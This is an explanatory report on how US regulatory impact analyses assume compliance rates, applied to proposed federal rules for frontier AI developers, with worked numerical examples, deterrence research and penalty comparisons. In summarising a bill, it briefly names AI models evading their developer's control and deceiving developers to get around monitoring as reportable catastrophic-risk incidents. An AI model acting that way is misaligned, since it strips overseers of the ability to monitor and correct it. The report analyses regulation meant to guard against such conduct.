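# Compliance-rate assumptions in regulatory impact analyses of rules for frontier AI developers

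## What is a compliance-rate assumption?

A compliance-rate assumption is the figure, stated or implied, that a regulatory impact analysis uses for how much of the required conduct regulated firms will actually carry out. US federal agencies usually have to write such an analysis before issuing a major regulation, to estimate what the regulation will achieve and what it will cost. Most analyses assume 100 percent compliance, and the Environmental Protection Agency's guidance recommends this to its analysts as the usual starting point. It is less clear whether the same assumption suits a rule for the few companies that train the most capable AI models, or whether obeying such a rule would make a disaster any less likely.

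### How the analysis works

The duty to analyze a rule's impact comes mainly from Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking* (2024). Under the order, an agency planning a "significant" rule sends the draft and an assessment of its costs and benefits to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House Office of Management and Budget. That office reviews the rule once as a proposal and again in its final form. For rules with the largest economic effects, the agency must also quantify, as far as it can, the costs and benefits of both the rule and reasonable alternatives.

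The threshold for that fuller analysis was $100 million a year in economic effect until 2023, when President Biden raised it to $200 million through Executive Order 14094. The Economic Policy Institute reports in *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review* that President Trump has since revoked the order, so the threshold is presumably $100 million again.

A regulatory impact analysis is broader than a cost-benefit analysis because it can also cover cost-effectiveness and who gains or loses. It is rarely the only basis for deciding on a rule. The Congressional Research Service describes it as one input among several, along with the statute and the administration's priorities. But its numbers affect which alternative looks best, and they are the part outsiders can check.

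In a regulatory impact analysis, the analyst compares a baseline scenario without the rule to a policy scenario with it. The benefit is the harm that occurs in the baseline but not in the policy scenario, so the analyst has to say what firms will do in both.

Agencies take the details from Circular A-4, the Office of Management and Budget's guidance on how to measure and report benefits and costs. In November 2023, *Issuance of Revised OMB Circular No. A-4, “Regulatory Analysis”* (2023) replaced the September 2003 text with a revision. In early 2025, the White House (2025) issued Executive Order 14192, which directed the office to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 text. The 2003 text is therefore in force, and no later revision appears to have replaced it. The 2023 version had more advice on effects that are hard to express in dollars, which would have been useful for a rule about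 rare disasters.

### A worked case

Suppose 100 plants each cause $1 million of harm a year, and a rule requires every plant to install a device that halves its harm. The baseline harm is $100 million a year. If all 100 plants comply, it falls to $50 million, so the rule's annual benefit is $50 million. If only 80 comply, the benefit is $40 million, and an analyst who assumed full compliance would have overstated it by a quarter.

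The calculation is a product of three numbers:

benefit = baseline harm × compliance rate × effectiveness

The compliance rate is the share of the required conduct that firms carry out. Effectiveness is the share of the targeted harm that disappears when a firm complies in full. If a rule targets $100 million of harm from 100 plants by requiring a device that removes half of it, 80 percent compliance gives a benefit of $100 million × 0.8 × 0.5 = $40 million. The two rates are easy to confuse because they are multiplied together. If all 100 plants fitted a device that removed only 40 percent of the harm, the benefit would also be $40 million, and if the device did nothing, the benefit would be zero at any compliance rate. Low compliance calls for inspectors or heavier fines, but these do not make a weak device work better, so it has to be replaced.

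Overestimating compliance also differs from overestimating effectiveness in how it affects costs. If the device costs each plant $200,000 a year, full compliance costs $20 million and leaves a net benefit of $30 million. At 80 percent compliance, the cost falls to $16 million and the net benefit to $24 million, but each dollar spent still yields $2.50 of benefit. If compliance is 100 percent but effectiveness is 15 percent instead of 50, the plants still spend $20 million, and the benefit is only $15 million. An overestimate of effectiveness can therefore make a bad rule look good, which an overestimate of compliance alone often cannot do. This difference holds only if noncompliant firms also avoid the cost. If 20 plants buy the device and leave it switched off, the cost remains $20 million while the benefit falls to $40 million.

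Those 20 plants may even be within the law, if the rule says only "install" and not "install and operate". Formal compliance means doing what the text requires, whether or not that reduces the harm. How far it differs from real protection depends a good deal on how the rule is drafted.

The estimated benefit also depends on the baseline. If 30 of the plants had already fitted the device before the rule, baseline harm would be $85 million, and full compliance would still reduce it to $50 million. The rule's benefit would then be only $35 million. An analyst who overlooked those 30 plants would overstate the benefit by including reductions that firms had already made.

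Finally, "80 percent compliance" is ambiguous unless it is clear what it is a percentage of. Suppose the 20 plants that don't comply are the dirtiest and cause $2 million of harm each, while the other 80 cause $750,000 each. Total harm is still $100 million, and 80 percent of plants comply, but those plants account for only 60 percent of the harm, and the benefit is $30 million. Such differences may average out across 100 plants but may not across a handful of firms, so a compliance rate for AI developers means little without a note on whether it is a share of firms, duties or risk.

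### The developers, the risk and the duties

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The bill places heavier duties on richer firms. A "large" frontier developer has had gross revenues above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the preceding 36 months, counting its affiliates. For a "very large" one, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

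Catastrophic risk, in the same bill, is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three kinds of behavior:

- the model gives help that is not publicly available toward a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
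- it acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- it evades the control of its developer or user

Other laws set different thresholds. The definition does not specify how likely such an incident is. The 100 plants cause a known $100 million of harm every year, whereas the harm in an AI rule's baseline is a small or disputed probability multiplied by a very large loss, and the statute sets only a minimum for that loss.

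Four kinds of duty recur in the proposals.

One requirement is to publish a safety framework, in which the developer states which dangers it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would have to write a framework, put it into practice, comply with it and post it online. The framework would have to cover the thresholds at which a capability counts as dangerous, how the developer decides whether to release a model or use it internally, and how it protects the model's weights (the trained numbers that make up the model) from theft.

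Every frontier developer would also have to report critical safety incidents. It would have 72 hours to notify a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security once it had good reason to believe that one had occurred. These incidents include theft of weights, loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell law enforcement.

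The bill regulates testing through the developer's framework, which describes how the developer will assess dangerous capabilities. The developer then publishes the assessments and their results when it releases a new model. The bill doesn't list tests that a model must pass, so a company whose framework requires little testing could do little and still comply, unless the Under Secretary's minimum requirements for frameworks are strict enough to prevent it.

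The last duty is to submit to audit, and the drafters separated compliance from effectiveness. Once a year, a large developer would hire an independent auditor to check whether it had "substantially complied" with its own framework. This audit measures the compliance rate. Very large developers would also have to retain a licensed independent verification organization, which would report at least every six months on whether the framework and the company's safeguards are adequate to the risk. These reports come closer to estimating effectiveness, although the benchmark is loose, because mitigation counts as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

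### What federal rule is at issue

The United States appears to have no general binding federal rule on frontier model safety. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey that the law firm Crowell & Moring published in November, covers frontier safety duties only as bills and lawmakers' outlines. The federal government has a voluntary arrangement, and several proposals would go further. Some states and the European Union have binding laws.

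The voluntary arrangement comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at cyber operations. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), results from that process set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Coverage therefore depends on measured cyber capability, not on computing power or revenue.

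Developers of covered models may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share a model with other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out reading this as mandatory licensing or preclearance, the trade publication MeriTalk reports. The agencies had until August 1 to design the framework, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). It was still not public in mid-October, as Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). His title suggests that he doubts the framework is voluntary. Either way, the order imposes no legal duty on developers, so they cannot violate it. It belongs in the baseline of any later analysis, because a developer that already gives the government this access is doing part of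 what a testing rule would require.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and would fall under the law, has shared a draft bill with members of Congress. The law firm Baker Botts summarizes it in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Covered developers would have to test for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers, and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators registered with the department would review each developer regularly. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that it posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage. The draft is based on a framework Anthropic published in June, which would cover a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual spending on AI research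 exceeds $1 billion. As of early November, the bill was still an early, private draft. Baker Botts doesn't mention whether the bill tells Commerce to write regulations, though it would be hard to run a registration system for evaluators without some.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10, and it is now with the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. As MeriTalk describes the bill, the Commerce Department would write the regulations in coordination with the Defense Department and the National Security Agency (NSA). Developers would have to give the NSA access to each covered model before release, along with information on training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to examine the model for dangerous cyber, chemical, biological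 and radiological capabilities. Release would generally depend on the developer carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. A company could therefore comply fully and still release a model that the government had not finished examining, in which case full compliance would have achieved very little.

The FRONTIER Act, written by Representatives Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, has the most explicit timetable for regulations. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office lists three rulemakings due within 180 days of enactment. They cover the minimum contents of safety frameworks, the licensing of verification organizations, and the criteria for when a model or framework has changed enough to trigger new duties. Violating the reporting and audit provisions would carry civil penalties of up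 to $1 million per violation per day. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and defying that order would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day.

Obernolte introduced the bill on July 23 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), and by mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors. In September he hoped for a committee hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The midterm elections then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that by December 1 Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the text and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would widen incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Any bill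 that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The example used here is a hypothetical Commerce Department regulation under a statute resembling the FRONTIER Act. It would set out what a handful of developers must put in their frameworks, report, test and open to auditors. Executive Order 12866 would apply because Commerce is an ordinary executive department. The department would also have to estimate the paperwork burden, because the rule would collect information from firms. It would have about six months to complete the rule, including public comment and White House review. That would leave little time to study how developers behave, so full compliance would be a convenient assumption.

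Its analysts would also face a difficult choice of baseline. The statute itself would impose most of the duties, and the regulation would fill in the minimum standards, so the estimated benefit would depend heavily on whether the "world without the rule" still included the statute. The bill as introduced would also bar states from imposing new duties on transparency, audit and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, and Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. If developers would have obeyed those laws anyway, analysts can credit the federal rule only with what it adds to them.

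## Why do US agencies usually assume full compliance?

US agencies usually assume full compliance because they rarely have good evidence for another rate and the assumption prevents analyses of related rules from counting the same reduction twice. Federal guidance has accepted full compliance as a starting point, but has also told analysts to try other rates when the evidence supports them. For many rules, the assumed rate has little effect on whether benefits exceed costs, but it matters a great deal when the firms that don't comply differ from those that do.

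### What the guidance says

The 2003 text of Circular A-4, which is in force again, discusses compliance as part of the baseline. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center (2023), which compared this text with the 2023 draft, says the 2003 text tells agencies to consider how far firms comply with existing regulations and how markets and other outside conditions are likely to change. This guidance leaves open how much compliance an analyst should assume for the new rule.

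The Office of Management and Budget's (OMB's) revised *Circular No. A-4* (2023) described full compliance with a new rule as "often a reasonable default" when no evidence suggested that firms would do less or more than the rule required, or when compliance made no material difference to the result. In other situations, OMB generally wanted an agency that assumed full compliance to explain why it expected strong compliance and whether a different kind of rule would make compliance more likely. OMB suggested that the explanation cover the enforcement strategy, the staff and money that strategy would need, and whether the agency would have them.

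That section was in effect only briefly. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the revised circular applied to proposed rules from March 1, 2024, but to most final rules only from January 1, 2025, a few weeks before its withdrawal. Analysts can still use the section's reasoning, but they can no longer cite it as White House policy.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives its economists more detailed advice in its *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses* (third edition, December 2024). In most cases, EPA advises them to assume full compliance in both the baseline and the policy scenario, then add scenarios with other compliance rates where evidence supports them. The rate for a new rule should generally be based on how the same sector has complied with related rules. If economists use any scenario other than full compliance, they should discuss how sensitive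 the results are to the rate.

EPA's guidelines also address industries that no agency has regulated before. Data on their compliance usually will not exist, so EPA advises analysts to expect behavior consistent with "similar regulations of similar entities". The guidelines do not bind the Commerce Department, but its analysts would face the same lack of data in assessing a federal rule for frontier developers and could use the same method. However, EPA does not define "similar". A frontier developer has something in common with a bank, a drug company and a chemical manufacturer, and the analyst's choice of comparison will largely determine the assumed compliance rate.

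EPA describes assuming full compliance with existing rules in the baseline as common practice, even where some firms are known to break them. If monitors, inspections or enforcement actions reveal significant compliance problems, the analyst may instead build a "current practice" baseline from actual compliance rates. When the current rate is unknown and could substantially affect net benefits, EPA suggests running the analysis against both a full-compliance and a partial-compliance baseline.

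It is unclear how firmly EPA still supports this edition, which relies on the withdrawn 2023 circular. In January 2026 the agency also announced, in a rule on gas turbines, that it would stop putting dollar values on the health benefits of cutting air pollution while it considered other techniques. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) reports that EPA would still quantify the emissions reductions. Because this affects how the agency values reductions and has no direct bearing on whether firms make them, the advice on compliance could survive the change.

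### Why full compliance is the starting point

The guidance lets analysts assume full compliance without evidence but requires evidence for a lower rate, such as 80 percent. When a rule is the first of its kind, that evidence usually doesn't exist, so analysts assume 100 percent. The figure therefore often reflects a lack of data rather than a finding that firms comply.

Estimating what a rule would do if firms followed it can also help officials choose between alternatives, such as a strict limit and a lenient one. If the analyst assumes 100 percent compliance with both, any difference in the results comes from the limits themselves. If the analyst guesses a separate compliance rate for each, the difference may come from the guesses instead.

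The most technical reason is to avoid double counting. Suppose a source emits 100 units of pollution. Rule one allows 80, so the agency credits it with removing 20, but the source makes only half the cut and still emits 90. Rule two then allows 60. If the agency uses actual emissions of 90 as the baseline and assumes full compliance with the new limit, it credits rule two with removing 30. The agency has now credited the two rules with removing 50 units, although full compliance with both would remove only 40. It has counted 10 units twice, once under each rule, because the source failed to cut them under rule one.

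The error grows with each additional rule. The table adds a third rule, which allows 40 units, on the assumption that the source always makes half of the total cut required of it.

| Method | Rule one | Rule two | Rule three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance in both baseline and policy scenario | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Actual emissions in the baseline, full compliance in the policy scenario | 20 | 30 | 40 | 90 |
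| Half compliance in both | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

EPA warns against the method in the middle row. It overstates costs as well as benefits, because each analysis counts again the cost of equipment that an earlier analysis had already included. If every analysis assumes full compliance, the total is 60 units, which is what the three rules require.

But the bottom row also adds up, and it is the only one that matches what the source does. To avoid double counting, an analyst must treat compliance the same way in the baseline and the policy scenario, unless there is reason to think the new rule will change it. The rate does not have to be 100 percent. Assuming 100 percent lets an analyst be consistent without knowing how firms really behave, but in this example it produces an estimate twice as large as the true reduction.

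The full-compliance default fails for a rule whose purpose is to improve compliance. Suppose the agency drops rule two and instead requires continuous monitoring, so that the source obeys rule one and emissions fall from 90 to 80. A full-compliance baseline already puts emissions at 80, so the monitoring rule appears to achieve nothing and to cost firms only the monitors. OMB used a similar case to argue that the baseline for such a rule should reflect the best evidence on actual compliance.

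EPA's guidelines describe how some drivers put leaded gasoline into cars that required unleaded fuel. This increased the cars' emissions and was part of the reason for banning lead from gasoline. An analyst who assumed that every driver used the right fuel would have omitted the benefit of preventing those extra emissions.

Correcting the baseline in this way brings back the problem of double counting. The agency credited rule one with 20 units when it issued that rule, and now credits the monitoring rule with 10 of the same units. OMB accepted this overlap, noting in a footnote that the most useful analysis for a decision does not always produce figures that can be summed across rules. It suggested publishing a new, lower estimate for the earlier rule. EPA puts more weight on the running total. OMB's approach suits an official deciding on the monitoring rule, who needs to know that emissions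 are really 90, while EPA's suits someone adding up the benefits of 20 years of regulation, who needs each unit counted only once.

### When the default changes the verdict

In the example of the 100 plants, lower compliance reduced benefits and costs by the same proportion, so it did not change whether the rule's benefits exceeded its costs. Lower compliance can change that result when firms disobey because compliance is expensive for them.

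In a hypothetical group of ten plants, each would produce a benefit of $10 by complying. Complying would cost eight of them $6 each and the other two $30 each.

| Who complies | Benefits | Costs | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten plants | $100 | $108 | −$8.00 |
| 80 percent, at random (on average) | $80 | $86.40 | −$6.40 |
| Only the eight low-cost plants | $80 | $48 | +$32.00 |

The compliance rate is 80 percent in both of the lower rows, but the rule is still a bad idea in one and a good idea in the other. EPA tells analysts to identify the reason for noncompliance because it can determine whether net benefits are positive or negative. According to OMB, if high costs explain the noncompliance, analysts will usually get a more accurate figure by estimating costs separately for the firms that comply than by multiplying the total cost by the share of firms complying. In the example,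 multiplying gives $86.40, while the eight plants that comply spend $48.

It would be odd to defend a rule on the ground that the right firms will break it. It is better to conclude that the agency has found an alternative, which is to exempt those firms. OMB noted that waivers and exemptions work much like noncompliance in an analysis. Exempting the two expensive plants would also yield $32, without leaving two firms in violation.

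Selective noncompliance can also turn a rule's net gain into a net loss. Suppose the costs are the same, but the two expensive plants are also the most harmful, so that their compliance is worth $60 each and that of the other eight is worth only $5 each. Full compliance now produces $160 of benefits for $108, a net gain of $52. If the two expensive plants don't comply, the other eight spend $48 to produce $40 of benefits, a net loss of $8. An analysis that assumed full compliance would have supported a rule whose costs exceed its benefits. This case seems more worrying for AI than the previous one, because a developer whose model is close to a dangerous threshold may have the most to lose from a delayed release and the most risk to remove.

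If some costs don't depend on the compliance rate, a low rate can also turn a rule's net benefit into a net loss. In the earlier example, the 100 plants produced $50 million of benefits for $20 million, a net gain of $30 million under full compliance. Suppose the government also spends $12 million a year running the program, regardless of how many plants comply. At a compliance rate of *c*, the net benefit in millions of dollars is then 30*c* − 12, which is zero when *c* is 0.4. EPA calls such a value a switch point. Below 40 percent compliance, the rule's costs exceed its benefits. An analyst who has no idea of the true rate can still ask whether it is likely to be below 40 percent, which is easier than estimating the rate.

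Fixed costs of this kind would matter more for a rule that covers only a handful of companies. An office that licenses outside verifiers and receives incident reports needs much of the same staff whether three or five developers comply. With five developers, an 80 percent compliance rate means that one does not comply, and the result depends on which one.

Assuming full compliance may also change which alternative looks best. Suppose a lenient rule requires firms to cut 40 units of harm and a strict one requires a cut of 60. Under full compliance, the strict rule is more protective. But as OMB pointed out, firms often fall short when obeying costs them more than they expect to lose by disobeying. The strict rule costs more to obey. If firms carry out all of the lenient rule but only 60 percent of the strict one, the lenient rule cuts more harm, 40 units compared with 36.

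A firm can also comply fully without buying the equipment. EPA expects analysts to model how a profit-maximizing firm would respond, which might mean changing its process, reducing its output, moving or leaving the industry. In the ten-plant example, suppose that each expensive plant could close at a cost of $20 in lost value instead of spending $30. All ten plants would still be within the law, but total costs would fall to $88 and the net benefit would rise from minus $8 to at least $12. A frontier developer would have comparable choices. Under a law that applies above a certain amount of training compute, it could train a model just below the threshold and comply fully without taking on any of the duties.

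### When agencies use another figure

EPA's own example of a departure from assuming full compliance is its 2008 lead paint rule for contractors working on older buildings (the Lead Renovation, Repair, and Painting Program Rule). The agency assumed 75 percent compliance when estimating both benefits and costs. It took that figure from the construction industry's record under earlier workplace health and safety regulations.

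The agency used the method of "similar regulations of similar entities." The earlier rules covered much the same firms but protected workers, while the new one mainly protected people living in the buildings. The match was imperfect, but it gave the agency a number that outsiders could check. However, applying a single rate to benefits and costs could not show whether noncompliance changed whether the rule's benefits exceeded its costs. For that, the agency would have needed to know which contractors were not complying. If they tended to work in the most contaminated homes, a flat 75 percent would overstate the benefits.

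Agencies can also depart from the default by showing results for several possibilities without choosing between them. In 2019, EPA analyzed the repeal of a 2015 rule that had defined which waters federal law protects. The effect of the repeal depended on whether states would keep regulating their waters to the 2015 standard, which nobody knew, so EPA used several baselines to show the range of results. The same technique can be used when the uncertainty is about whether firms will comply rather than how state governments will act. OMB proposed something similar for a rule whose start an agency has delayed. The analyst would measure the effect of the delay against full compliance, and again against a baseline that accounted for the agency's enforcement plans and resources.

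EPA is more cautious about assuming that firms will do more than the law requires. It accepts this assumption in limited circumstances, such as when a firm wants a margin of safety against accidental violations or when the cheapest available process pollutes less than the limit. OMB's list of reasons for exceeding requirements included pressure from customers and shareholders. In each case, the analyst has to count the extra costs along with the extra benefits. Similarly, if firms act before a rule takes effect and the analyst credits the rule with the benefits, the analyst must also count the costs.

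### How well the assumption holds up

Agencies could test the assumption of full compliance by checking what firms did under old rules, but they rarely do. EPA acknowledges that such studies of its rules are uncommon and that researchers have done them where data happened to be available. Most examine only some of a rule's effects. Researchers may be able to establish how emissions changed after a rule took effect but not whether anyone's health improved, or which equipment firms installed but not how much the industry spent in total.

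Agencies assume full compliance when they have no contrary evidence, but they have little contrary evidence partly because they don't look for it. This weakens the case for assuming full compliance by default. An uncorrected overestimate in one analysis can then carry over into the next.

The existing evidence is also hard to interpret. Firms may spend less than an agency forecast because some of them didn't comply, or because they found cheaper ways to comply. OMB cited a 2023 review by Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton in connection with evidence that costs fall as firms gain experience with new equipment. Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations by measuring spending alone, even though the public gets all the promised protection if firms complied more cheaply and less if some didn't comply.

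EPA describes two better approaches. Researchers can compare regulated facilities with similar ones that were not regulated, or they can track changes over time if data exist for several years before and after a rule. Neither would be easy for frontier AI. A federal rule would cover every developer above the threshold at once, leaving no close comparison group, and models change so much from year to year that a simple before-and-after comparison would reveal little about the rule's effect. EPA is also considering writing data collection into new rules from the start. That seems more promising for frontier AI, since the annual audits in the FRONTIER Act would record which duties each large developer had carried out.

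A reasonable argument for the default is that an invented rate may be no better than 100 percent. If an analyst picks 80 percent without evidence, the estimate looks more realistic but has no firmer basis, and it is harder to compare with estimates for other rules. Discretion over the rate would also let an agency improve its results. In the ten-plant example, an agency that wanted to issue the rule could assume that the two expensive plants would disobey, turning a loss of $8 into a gain of $32. A fixed convention makes this kind of adjustment easier to spot.

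Readers can also use only a limited number of scenarios. EPA points out that three uncertain inputs with two possible values each produce eight estimates of net benefits. It prefers a main estimate with a sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst varies one input at a time and reports how the result changes.

These arguments support analyzing full compliance first. They are much weaker as reasons to present only that scenario, because a sensitivity analysis does not require knowing the exact compliance rate and takes little extra work. If the likely violators have unusually high compliance costs or pose unusually high risks, varying a single average rate will not show how their violations would change the rule's costs and benefits. The analyst then has to estimate the effects of noncompliance by particular firms. This is practical for five AI developers, though it would be hard for thousands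 of building contractors.

Choosing a realistic compliance rate for frontier AI developers would be harder. EPA's 75 percent came from an industry of many small firms, most unknown to the public and unlikely to meet an inspector on any given job. Frontier developers are few, rich and closely watched, so an analyst could not simply apply the same figure to them.

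## Would a few highly visible firms comply more reliably?

Frontier developers would probably be more reliable than building contractors at complying with duties that outsiders can easily check, such as publishing a safety framework. The case is weaker when a duty delays a developer in a race with its rivals and only its own staff can observe compliance, as with testing a model before using it internally. Even with so few developers, a high average compliance rate leaves a good chance that at least one breaks the rule.

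### The deterrence model

Economists usually start from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treats breaking the law as a choice between expected gains and expected costs. Heyes, in a review of environmental enforcement, gives the version for firms. A firm that cares only about its expected profit complies if

cost of complying ≤ chance of detection × penalty

A firm that violates a rule saves the cost of complying. Suppose that cost is $10 million, and the regulator catches half of all violators and fines each one $15 million. The expected penalty is $7.5 million, less than the firm would save, so the firm violates. It would comply if the regulator caught more than two-thirds of violators or raised the fine above $20 million.

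Compliance costs differ between firms, so the same fine deters some and not others. Costs and the chance of detection also vary between duties within one firm. Posting a safety framework costs a developer very little, and anyone can check its website. Waiting 30 days to release a model could cost a great deal, and an unreported incident may never come to light. The deterrence model therefore predicts almost full compliance with the duty to post a framework, and much less with the waiting period and incident reporting unless the penalties are large. A single compliance rate for each developer would hide these differences.

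This simple model predicts less compliance than economists have seen. According to Heyes and Rickman's *Regulatory dealing*, the EPA rarely pursues the violators it finds, and those it does pursue face an expected penalty well below the cost of complying, yet firms comply much of the time. Economists call this the Harrington paradox, after Winston Harrington, who proposed an explanation in 1988.

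In Harrington's model, the regulator sorts firms into two groups by their record. It inspects one group rarely, and inspects the other often and fines it more heavily. A firm that gets caught moves to the strict group and has to earn its way back. Suppose complying costs $10 million a year, and the regulator catches one violator in ten and fines it $20 million. The expected fine is only $2 million. But if getting caught also brings years of close inspection, costing another $100 million in staff time and delays, the expected cost of violating rises to $12 million and the firm complies. Gray and Shadbegian (2005) note that firms would therefore invest in compliance early to get into the lightly inspected group.

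Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested the model in a laboratory by moving participants between two such groups. Compliance changed less sharply than the model predicted, which they attributed to participants' limited rationality. The mechanism may also be weak for frontier AI because it needs a lenient group that firms want to stay in, and a regulator with five companies to watch might inspect all of them closely from the start.

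Another explanation, from Heyes and Rickman, is that the agency tolerates some violations in exchange for compliance elsewhere. That seems plausible for a regulator that deals with the same few developers on many duties. The regulator might overlook a late report from a company that gives its examiners good access to new models. An analyst counting compliance duty by duty would record a violation, even though the exchange might have lowered the risk.

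Part of the puzzle may also come from poor measurement. Heyes warns that true compliance rates are probably lower than official ones.

### What fines did at paper mills

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, measured how firms respond when a regulator fines one of them. They used data from 1988 to 1996 on 217 large American pulp and paper mills, which had to report their discharges of two common water pollutants every month. Regulators in 23 jurisdictions inspected each mill about once a year. For each fine, Shimshack and Ward used a statistical model to predict the state's violation rate with and without the fine. They accounted for lasting differences between mills and for regulators' tendency to inspect mills they suspected of violations.

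One additional fine reduced the probability of a violation across the whole state by about 64 percent in the following year and 27 percent the year after. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. Formal notices and orders without a fine had no detectable effect, and an extra inspection had much less effect than an extra fine. The size of the fine had a fairly weak effect, with a 1 percent larger fine reducing violations by 0.11 percent. Shimshack and Ward interpret these results to mean that mills learned from each fine how willing the regulator was to punish.

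In an average month, slightly more than 2 percent of mills were in violation, so cutting that share by 64 percent would raise monthly compliance only from about 98 percent to a little over 99 percent. An analyst who assumed full compliance for this industry would have been nearly right about any given month, but 99 of the 217 mills violated their limits at least once over the whole period.

Broader evidence supports this. Gray and Shimshack (2011), in *The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement*, reviewed studies mostly of US pollution rules and found that enforcement reduced later violations at the targeted firm and at others. It also reduced emissions significantly, so the effect went beyond paperwork. But Alm and Shimshack, in *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, conclude that deterrence cannot explain all of firms' behavior.

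Fines are also a small part of what enforcement costs firms. The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement* (2012) reports that EPA enforcement actions in fiscal year 2011 led to $168 million in fines and required companies to invest about $19 billion in pollution control, so fines made up less than 1 percent of the total. A developer might likewise fear an order to retest or withdraw a model much more than the accompanying fine.

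If paper mills learned from each other's fines, five developers with one federal regulator presumably would too. But a rule that covers only five companies might go years without a fine, and *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack, 2007) found suggestive evidence that the effect of a regulator's reputation fades.

### Fines compared with revenue

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), which took the figure from the company's amended stock-market filing. Quarterly results are normally unaudited, and one quarter is an uncertain guide to a year. At that quarter's rate, annual revenue would be about $68 billion, or $129,000 a minute, so a $1 million fine would equal a little less than eight minutes of revenue.

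A fine of 3 percent of annual turnover, the kind of ceiling found in the European Union's AI Act, looks much heavier. It equals 11 days of revenue, or about $2 billion at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. But if the law uses turnover from the previous financial year, the fine is smaller for a company growing this fast. *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.585 billion. Three percent of that is $138 million, or about 18 hours of revenue at the company's 2026 rate.

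| Penalty | Amount | Time to earn it at $68 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| One fine of $1 million | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| 3 percent of 2025 turnover | $138 million | 18 hours |
| $1 million a day for a year | $365 million | 2 days |
| 3 percent of turnover at the 2026 rate | $2 billion | 11 days |

The FRONTIER Act's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation per day, so a year-long violation could cost more than twice 3 percent of Anthropic's 2025 turnover. Whether a penalty accumulates daily can therefore matter more than its stated amount. Accumulation adds little to the penalty for a short violation, such as releasing a model a few days too early.

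These comparisons show whether a company would notice a fine, but in Becker's model the decision to comply depends on how the fine compares with the gain from violating. Suppose a new model would add 5 percent to revenue of $68 billion a year, and a testing rule delays its release by 30 days. The delay costs the developer about $280 million in revenue, though less in profit, because running the model also costs money. If the developer released the model immediately and was fined $1 million for each of the 30 days, it would owe $30 million. Even if detection were certain, the fine would equal only about a ninth of the extra revenue. With a 50 percent chance of detection, the fine would have to be about $560 million for the expected penalty to match that revenue.

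Risking a fine on this scale to avoid posting a framework would make no sense for a developer, because posting one costs so little. The concern is about the expensive duties. Admati, Pfleiderer and Atkinson (2026) argue in *Profitable Misconduct* that enforcement often fails to deter corporations from breaking the law and causing serious harm, and AI developers are in a similar position with these duties.

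### What else a developer could lose

The best argument for high compliance is that a fine would be among the smallest consequences of getting caught. Anthropic's 2025 results included a $1.5 billion settlement of *Bartz*, a copyright case brought by authors, equal to about a third of its revenue that year. A company that had broken a safety rule before an accident would presumably find it harder to defend itself in court. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that advocacy groups are already suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned investors that catastrophic risks from AI could expose it to product liability and damage its reputation.

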